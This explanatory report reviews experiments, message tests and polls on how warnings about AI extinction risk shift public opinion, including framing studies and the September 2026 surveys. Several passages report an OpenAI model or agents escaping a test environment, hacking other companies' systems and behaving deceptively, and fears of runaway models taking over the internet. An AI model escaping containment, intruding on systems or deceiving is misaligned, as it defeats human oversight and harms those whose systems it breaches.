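Newcomers probably moved most because regulars had heard the arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing might understand human values, but two people are too few to support that. The study also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone shaken by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much about the subject.

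The Harvard surveys had no comparison group, so the six-point rise also includes the effect of anything else that happened between them, such as sitting for an hour among people who were already worried. The Zurich experiments deal with this problem by assigning people to groups at random. The Harvard organisers could have done the same by drawing lots among everyone who wanted to come, sending half to hear Soares and half to a lecture on black holes. Each half would have had about the same mix of worried and sceptical people, so if the first half ended the evening more frightened of AI than the other half, the likely cause would be the talk. In addition, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the remaining answers make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

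Random assignment would still not tell us about people who would never go to such an event. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 participants already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The talk shows what can happen when people who are already concerned spend an hour on the subject, which campaigners may well find useful, but it is little evidence about everybody else.

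The audience at a public debate, by contrast, hardly moved. In June 2023, in Canada's Munk Debates series, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion at the start. Although 92% said they could change their minds, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% did, and the shift was towards the sceptics. Even the direction is uncertain, because the voting system failed at the end and some people may not have followed up by email, according to a comment on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

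This audience had also chosen to come and started out worried. The obvious difference is that two capable opponents had as much time to speak as the believers, which fits what happened when AI Impacts printed counterarguments. An interviewer who raises objections for the speaker to answer is much easier to deal with than opponents like these.

Spending more time on the arguments doesn't necessarily change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. They studied each other's arguments at length, and the journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that their beliefs would have moved far more if the dispute came from a lack of information or of exposure to opposing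 views. In an earlier tournament, the institute had paid participants for persuading one another, and few changed their minds. These people had settled views, like the experts at Harvard and the AI researchers whom Field failed to move with a single article.

### How large the effects are

The studies used different questions and scales, so the numbers below are only roughly comparable.

| Study | People | Comparison | Average change |
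|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first and third studies | 7,800 | Group that read nothing | +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point scale |
| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | One dummy argument | +1.3 percentage points |
| Georgiadis, in *Paper summary* | 500 | None | +6.8 percentage points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 | None | +4 to +11 percentage points |
| Harvard talk (Kestin and Soares) | 89 | None | +6 percentage points |

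A quarter of a point is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale. Because the question was partly about what AI is capable of, that 6% can't be read as six percentage points of probability. Hoes and Gilardi came to think their original wording had confused how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so they later asked about the two separately.

The gap between AI Impacts' 1.3 points and Georgiadis's 6.8 is more puzzling. Part of it may be real. A professional video featuring Stephen Hawking should persuade people more than a paragraph in a poll, and Georgiadis's participants started from a lower estimate, at a time when fewer people had heard the arguments. AI Impacts also asked about both disempowerment and extinction, and set no deadline. But Georgiadis's items were all openly alarming, and people who watch a video called "I Tried To Warn You" and are then asked the same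 question again can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better persuasion and how much from participants giving the answer they thought she wanted.

### Answers that please the questioner

Psychologists call this second possibility a demand effect, in which people give the answer that the researcher seems to want. They aren't necessarily lying. When a researcher shows people a warning and then asks them for a number, those with no firm opinion may feel that a higher number is the sensible reply.

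The wording of the question can make the measured effect much larger. When Wilson asked people directly whether a short text had changed their concern, 79% said they were more concerned. AI Impacts instead asked people for a probability estimate twice, and 20% gave a higher one the second time. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since people can become more concerned without revising a probability, but a gap that wide suggests that many people will report a change of mind if prompted to.

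The ratings that users give the campaigners' chatbot have the same weakness. A commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* points out that a score of 10 out of 10 doesn't mean the user was persuaded or will behave differently.

Random assignment removes some of these problems, but the group that reads about extinction can still guess the study's purpose and answer to please the researchers. Research on conspiracy theories offers a partial check. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had 2,193 Americans talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed, or in some cases read a single message from the AI. They told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If people had only been trying to please the researchers, making the goal obvious should have produced a bigger change, but it made little difference. The test is imperfect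 because some of the others had no doubt guessed the goal, but researchers on AI risk could easily copy it.

Costello and colleagues also had some participants chat with the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. They needed this control group because they had picked people with strong beliefs, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has changed their minds (regression to the mean). Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the AI's arguments with changes that would have happened anyway.

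Belief in conspiracy theories still fell when the AI was brief, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when they replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the person. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without using facts or arguments, which suggests that reasons matter. AI Impacts did not tailor its arguments to what each reader already thought, which may be one reason they had so little effect. But tailored arguments might work less well for raising or lowering concern about AI risk, because there is usually hard evidence against a conspiracy theory about the past, and nobody can produce the same kind of evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

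### From a number to a conviction

All the AI studies measured opinions within minutes or hours of the message. Georgiadis did not check how long her effect lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. At that rate, her 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points, still more than AI Impacts found immediately. But the one-half estimate comes from research on other subjects, and AI is unusual in having new products and new alarms every week. A warning's effect might fade quickly amid that news, or later news might revive it.

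Experiments that show people a warning only once can also overstate or understate its effect. Paid participants read things they would normally scroll past, which makes the message look more persuasive than it would be outside the study. But people may otherwise encounter the same warning dozens of times, from a newspaper, a colleague and eventually a politician, and a one-off experiment doesn't measure the effect of that repetition.

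It is also unclear what people mean by the numbers they give. The median estimate of the chance of extinction in AI Impacts' polls was 11%, or about one in nine. One reader doubted that people meant it, since the world would look very different if the typical person really expected that. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling but cut their estimate from 26% to zero, explaining that most people expect AI to turn out well. Neither number is likely to have had much to do with what this person thought before the poll.

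After paying attention for an hour, 28% of the Harvard audience were very or completely confident in their estimates, up from 17% before. Most of the audience therefore left with a high estimate but only limited confidence in it. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that their beliefs had really changed. That may be right, though a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic audience can make people more confident as well as more worried.

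Participants' behaviour would be better evidence of what they believe than their ratings. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article discusses only the ratings. Even the petition would be a weak test, because signing takes a few seconds and someone who truly expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction would presumably be willing to do more.

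## Experiments on framing: extinction, fear, jobs, children and personal stories

Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message puts first. A campaigner who wants stricter rules for AI can open with human extinction, lost jobs or a child harmed by a chatbot. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should stop opening with it. Whether they are right depends on whether the message is meant to make people believe in the danger, support a policy, or act, for example by signing a petition or switching their vote. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

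### Why extinction might put people off

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in detail against using extinction messages. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, organisations that campaign on AI or run campaigns for others. They also want to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree with other campaigners about tactics. Their case draws on three findings from psychology.

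Extinction warnings might fail because people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to what they already believe. People would then notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but dismiss it. Decades of experiments support the theory, but when psychologists at a number of laboratories repeated a well-known one in a project called Many Labs 4, they found little sign of the effect. Defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. The evidence on AI does not fit the theory well either, since people who read Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines rated AI as more dangerous.

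Nuclear war is another difficulty, because *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, moved public opinion despite showing death on a vast scale. Trippenbach and colleagues say this was because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. They may be right, but their explanation suggests that unfamiliarity is the obstacle and that people can face the thought of mass death.

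People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but a person who assumes it will keep gaining the same amount as in the first six months would expect it to grow elevenfold. This bias is well established, even among highly educated people who know about it. It could make the pace of events in *AI 2027* feel unrealistic.

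However, the bias only explains why people might expect the danger later than it would come, and telling them that it is close does not necessarily alarm them. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable.

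The remaining finding, the self-reference effect, is that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. The evidence for this effect on memory is solid, but remembering a message is different from agreeing with it, and Trippenbach and colleagues have to assume that the effect carries over to political action. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to messages about AI.

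They also cite Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but remained very rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. This shows that a single tragedy can attract more attention than a summit or an open letter. Searches are weaker evidence of belief, because someone who worries about extinction has no particular reason to search for the phrase. The data end a year before September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject far more attention.

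### Which message wins a contest

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

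Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract states that it came last in every group.

The test compares the 18 messages only with one another, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it would persuade people. Participants also predicted what would make them act, but didn't have to act. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a serious weakness in a theme meant to mobilise voters.

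Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message can also distort a theme's score. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also warn of catastrophe, did moderately well. The result therefore counts against messages about extinction, but much less against warnings that somebody could use AI to kill a great many people.

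When people name their own fears, jobs again come first. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from 330 Americans, who mentioned reduced employment 144 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, bias 26 times and loss of privacy 17 times. Harm to children was not among the themes that at least ten people raised. The study predates the news about Raine, but it suggests that a message can move people on a subject they would not have brought up themselves.

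Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two audiences, found by sorting about 10,000 people in five countries into 20 groups according to their attitudes. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their work. "World Guardians" are older and richer, feel safer in their own jobs and worry more about society. Both groups vote and take part in civic life more than most people. But the researchers chose them partly because they already worried about AI and tended to act on their concerns. The published message test also does not show how either group responded to the 18 messages.

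### Fear, hope and credibility

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by making them afraid of a threat. In a survey experiment, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted the results online under that name, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to be in a control group. All three articles said that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear appeal emphasized the danger, the second article emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

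The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

The most effective article depended on the policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased it most, though not by a statistically significant margin, and Johanna attributes its lead partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. The fearful article produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to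 say they would read or talk about the risks.

This makes sense, because people who think disaster is close have a reason to want everything stopped, while people asked to back a new agency need to believe it could do the job. But with only one article for each emotion, nobody can tell whether the emotion or something else in the writing made the difference. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The preference for hope when promoting regulation is therefore a reasonable guess that should be tested with many more articles.

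### Whether it matters that AI sounds human

Critics often say that describing software as if it thinks and decides misleads the public about it. If so, catastrophe arguments might create fear just by using words like "want" and "deceive" for AI systems. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by giving people seven or eight pages of articles about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. One version included the claim that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred at the same point to "the mechanisms behind them".

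The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, safety testing or AI's effect on society. The final sample had 815 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, and years of reading such language might influence people more than one session. Still, campaigners probably gain little by making AI sound like a person, and sceptics who object to such language have not explained why people are afraid.

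Ninety-seven of the 815 participants read a different packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data fitted a real change in views on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a real change in confidence in safety testing 37 times better.

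The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the catastrophe argument. The packet seems to have made people gloomier about AI in general without clearly convincing them of that specific danger. The loss of confidence in safety testing is also less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading. They used the packet only to check that reading could change people's answers at all, so they did not compare its readers with a control group.

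### Writing yourself into the disaster

If people ignore AI catastrophe because it feels remote, a story about their own lives might help. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their circumstances and uses the answers to start a story about them. The participant continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the AI suggests phrases to accept or ignore. Neither of their two experiments was about AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 participants, those using the system imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The second, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

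Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with people who had read an expert's story on the same subject. In both experiments, the typical writer felt the issue was closer to their own life than about 64% of readers did, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect on policy views was less consistent. On satellites, the typical writer was more supportive of protective measures than about 71% of readers, but on science funding the typical writer was more supportive than only 56%. The writers did not clearly support science funding more than people who had used the system to write about something unrelated.

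People probably had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. A campaigner using this method for AI might therefore have had an easier task before September 2026, when fewer people had heard the arguments and taken a side.

The participants' comments also show how personal stories can go wrong. The 14-month wait made the danger vivid for some people, but others refused to believe it, and one found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. An AI-assisted attack that cut off card payments would suit this format well. Extinction would be much harder to present this way, because participants could only describe their lives in the months leading up to it.

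### From opinion to action

A warning about jobs can change what people want from politicians. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Some participants read a statement in which a fictitious politician warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The share who wanted politicians to intervene was 6.7 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group, where it was 64%.

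Menon and Zhang, by contrast, found that forecasts of job losses left policy preferences essentially unchanged. Their participants learned when jobs might be lost, whereas the participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment also heard a politician promise to do something about the losses. That may explain the different results, and it would fit Johanna's finding that people support regulation more when they think it will work. In Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, Magistro and Lee-Whiting found that information about automation changed how fair people thought it was for a firm to automate, but their policy preferences were relatively fixed.

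These experiments tested the general public. Job losses were the theme that worked best with voters, but they could be a poor way to worry investors, because a fund manager may expect them to lower wage bills and raise profits.

Battiston and colleagues offered participants real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% did, so stated intentions overestimated the number of signatures about fourteenfold. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement about AI made people about three percentage points less willing to sign, and the researchers conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation overall.

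A campaign also can't assume that the message that changes the most opinions will collect the most signatures. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments where people talked with an AI system about petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style in the first study, how much the conversations changed people's opinions was unrelated to how much they increased signing.

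Belief can also exist without either of the other two. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Campaigners are unlikely to persuade people who hold this belief but don't prioritise AI by giving them another argument about the probability of extinction.

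### Tests on American voters in 2026

Political groups in the United States tested AI messages on voters in 2026, and most of them had a policy to promote. One of them, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of almost 6,200 people, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations without naming their sources. Voters agreed most often (60%) with Pope Leo XIV's call for people who build AI to exercise moral judgement, while 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

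Toscano and Stone also asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Support was 70% if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. When the danger was specific, people were about as willing to punish companies for the futuristic case of a rogue AI as for the more familiar case of a teenager's suicide. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject anything that sounds like science fiction, although a power cut is far less serious than extinction.

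In another experiment, each participant considered one candidate for Congress with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Supporters of both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. None of the candidates took a position on extinction, so the experiment can't show whether such a position would have won fewer votes.

The AI Policy Institute (2026), in *The AI Safety Majority*, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Between 59% and 78% were in favour, depending on the wording. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, probably the policy closest to the catastrophe argument. The wordings described somewhat different policies, so the 19-point range is not purely an effect of framing. The institute also has a side in this debate, and accompanied another of its polls, *New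 Polling*, with a statement from the AI Policy Network that "we need AI legislation now".

The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants in its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

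In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, people who had dismissed such warnings as fearmongering now took them seriously.

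This is the clearest sign in any of the message tests that citing an event can persuade people when citing an authority does not. It is not proof, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, and admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. But a real incident gives people an example they can picture, which Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages cannot do. They may therefore be right to advise starting from concrete events but wrong to advise avoiding catastrophe.

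Engagious recommends a script that begins with jobs and harm to children, then turns to the escaped model, and only then to the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. It ends with specific regulations, which conservatives accepted more readily than "more regulation" in general, though some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them.

*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, by a volunteer for candidates who favour AI safety measures, reports that voters in 2026 had become willing to discuss existential risk when canvassers raised it directly on the doorstep. The volunteer worked in Democratic primaries in New York and California, and people who dislike the subject can close the door, so the voters who talked may not be typical. Canvassers may also misunderstand voters. Someone who agrees that "we could lose control of AI" may mean that large companies already control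 it and ordinary people don't.

### Whether support carries over to catastrophe

The practical objection to campaigning on jobs or children is that it may produce laws that address only those issues. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that different worries can combine into one political cause, as concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy did under the name "the environment". They argue that a scandal over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They accept that politicians might settle for age limits instead, so the strength of their reply depends on which policies result.

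| Policy | What it offers workers or children | What it does about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Keeps children away from harmful conversations | Almost nothing |
| Reports on layoffs caused by AI | Shows which jobs are disappearing | Almost nothing |
| Liability for harm | Makes companies pay when a product hurts someone | Encourages care, but no one could sue after an extinction |
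| Safety tests before release | Can catch products that endanger children | Helps only if the tests cover weapons and loss of control, and misses accidents before release |
| Limits on building more powerful systems | May slow the loss of jobs, but does little for children | Addresses the danger directly |

Some evidence supports the campaigners' reply. In the first round of dial tests, Engagious found that people supported all six policies it proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. A campaign may therefore not need to convince people of the danger to win their approval for policies that reduce it.

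But approval is not enough once legislators start to bargain. If an AI company's lobbyists offer to accept strict rules on children's chatbots in return for dropping tests for dangerous capabilities, voters who joined the campaign to protect children will have got what they wanted, and only people who care about catastrophe will have a reason to object. An alliance built on jobs could also break up over a complete halt to AI development, because shutting down such a large industry would put people out of work. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for testing and liability, but weak for a pause or a ban.

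The ethical objection is that campaigners who talk about jobs but mainly fear extinction are hiding their real reason for campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, and a person can sincerely care about both jobs and extinction. But few voters will read the paper, and voters who later discovered the campaigners' main concern might feel used. Critics already accuse AI companies of talking about extinction for hidden reasons, so campaigners who hide their own reasons would be open to the same charge. The Engagious script largely avoids this problem because it starts with jobs and children but also includes an open warning that AI might threaten humanity.

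## Polls before and after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, AI insiders warned of extinction, most American adults followed the news, and pollsters were asking about it within a week. This resembled, on a national scale, the experiments that researchers had been running on a few hundred or a few thousand people at a time. But there was no comparison group, and most of the polls used new questions. The polls therefore show what people believed afterwards much more clearly than what the warnings changed.

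### What people believed beforehand

In late October 2025, before the warnings, 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it.

Android Central reports that 61% of respondents to the same survey thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Since 53% and 61% add up to 114%, at least 14% must have said both that AI would probably destroy humanity and that it would probably never be cleverer than humans. Both could be true, because a fairly stupid system connected to nuclear weapons could do terrible damage. But many of these people probably agreed with whatever sounded plausible without thinking much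 about either statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

Public concern about extinction did not rise steadily after the two letters of 2023 made the argument famous. In April of that year, soon after the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, after the one-sentence statement on extinction. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs reported, though it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Concern rose again during 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

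Few people treated the danger as urgent. In the April 2023 poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In the June 2026 survey of 3,008 registered voters that Jain described, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only about 7% of that group named AI as one of their two top issues, compared with 6% of all voters surveyed. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to how high people ranked it as an issue.

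Jain suggested that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. His example was abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed that ending the right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

### The events of September

The first shock came over the summer, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company noticed at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to *Politico*, a Russian report in Kommersant on one of the polls that followed.

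On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later his former colleague Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described this as a personal estimate and added that Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

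Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on AI companies to slow down. Kommersant reported that he feared a "swarm" of runaway models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman said that, for safety reasons, OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Elon Musk also backed a slower pace.

Politicians responded quickly, but mostly with statements. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. On 15 September he appeared at a Washington forum with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who had endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. President Trump rejected a ban, saying America should lead the race. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so Congress could do little before the elections on 3 November. Ursula von der Leyen, the president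 of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause and invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the European Union could help.

### What the polls found

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% saw a moderate risk. Most coverage added the three figures together. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Kommersant reported in its headline that 63% believed in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse. Both headlines counted the 26% who saw a moderate risk, although those respondents had not said that they feared this outcome or believed it likely.

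Of respondents, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue, and 22% did not know. Among people who had voted in 2024, 16% of Republican voters and 13% of Democratic voters did not know. The share must therefore have been above 22% among people who had voted for neither party.

Public First asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. More than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk, and in France, Britain and Canada the share was close to two thirds, as in the United States. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the results, puts support for a pause between 45% in Germany and 51% in Britain. Britain was the only one of the six countries with a majority, although the report opens by saying that a majority wants a pause. Between 30% and 40% in each country preferred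 to carry on for the sake of the benefits.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September. Some 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first. More than half (55%) thought a slowdown would be a good thing, and 13% thought it would be a bad thing. About 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the warnings had reached far more people than any open letter or book.

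Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closest to the catastrophe argument, with a question about how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Of those adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

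Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but an even larger share worried about people misusing it. The public's main fear is therefore closer to the argument about weapons than to Carlsmith's argument about machines that seek power, even though September's news was largely about machines escaping control. AI Impacts' small polls had earlier suggested the same.

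### Majorities made by wording

These polls produced very different figures for what newspapers usually treat as one belief.

| Pollster | What people were judging | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
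| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI will cause the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned | 38% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
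| Jain, June 2026 (voters only) | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain | 17% |

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has good reason to be concerned. They might call the risk moderate, given what is at stake, but they would not call extinction likely. With that one view, they would be among the 73% and the 63% but not the 53% or the 27%.

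"Concerned" is ambiguous in another way. Some people answer with how much the possibility bothers them, given how likely they think it is. Others answer with how bad it would be, and in that sense almost everyone would be concerned about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's wording is also weak, because AI that "could potentially threaten" survival might never harm anyone.

"Moderate risk" is vague in a different way, because people with no firm view often choose an answer near the middle of a scale to commit themselves as little as possible. It was the most popular of Politico's answers among both Republican and Democratic voters. Politico's total is a majority, at 63%, only if it includes the people who chose "moderate risk". Without them it is 37%.

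Polls that ask what is "likely" can disagree widely, although the word should be the clearest of the three because it suggests a chance above one half. YouGov's 53% and Jain's 27% are both answers about likelihood, obtained less than eight months apart and both before September. Jain surveyed registered voters and YouGov surveyed all adults, but that can hardly explain a gap of 26 points. Being destroyed may sound less final than going extinct, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer for someone who means only that it could happen. The gap is larger than any change over time that pollsters have measured for the public as a whole, so comparing one firm's figure from before September with another's from afterwards cannot show whether opinion changed.

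Support for stopping AI depends just as much on the choices offered. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause when the main alternative was continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of the people who supported a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

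Some results do stay similar when the wording changes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to set limits on AI systems. Nine months earlier, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had reported that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach. Majorities this large do not depend on how anyone interprets "moderate". These policies would also require little of the public, because the companies would bear most of the cost and inconvenience.

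### What repeated questions reveal

To show a change in opinion, the same pollster must have asked a question in the same words before and after the warnings. Reuters and Ipsos did this when they asked about AI's impact on society. In September, 39% of Americans thought it was negative, up three points from August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The rise may be real, but two polls of about 1,277 people each can easily differ by nearly four points by chance.

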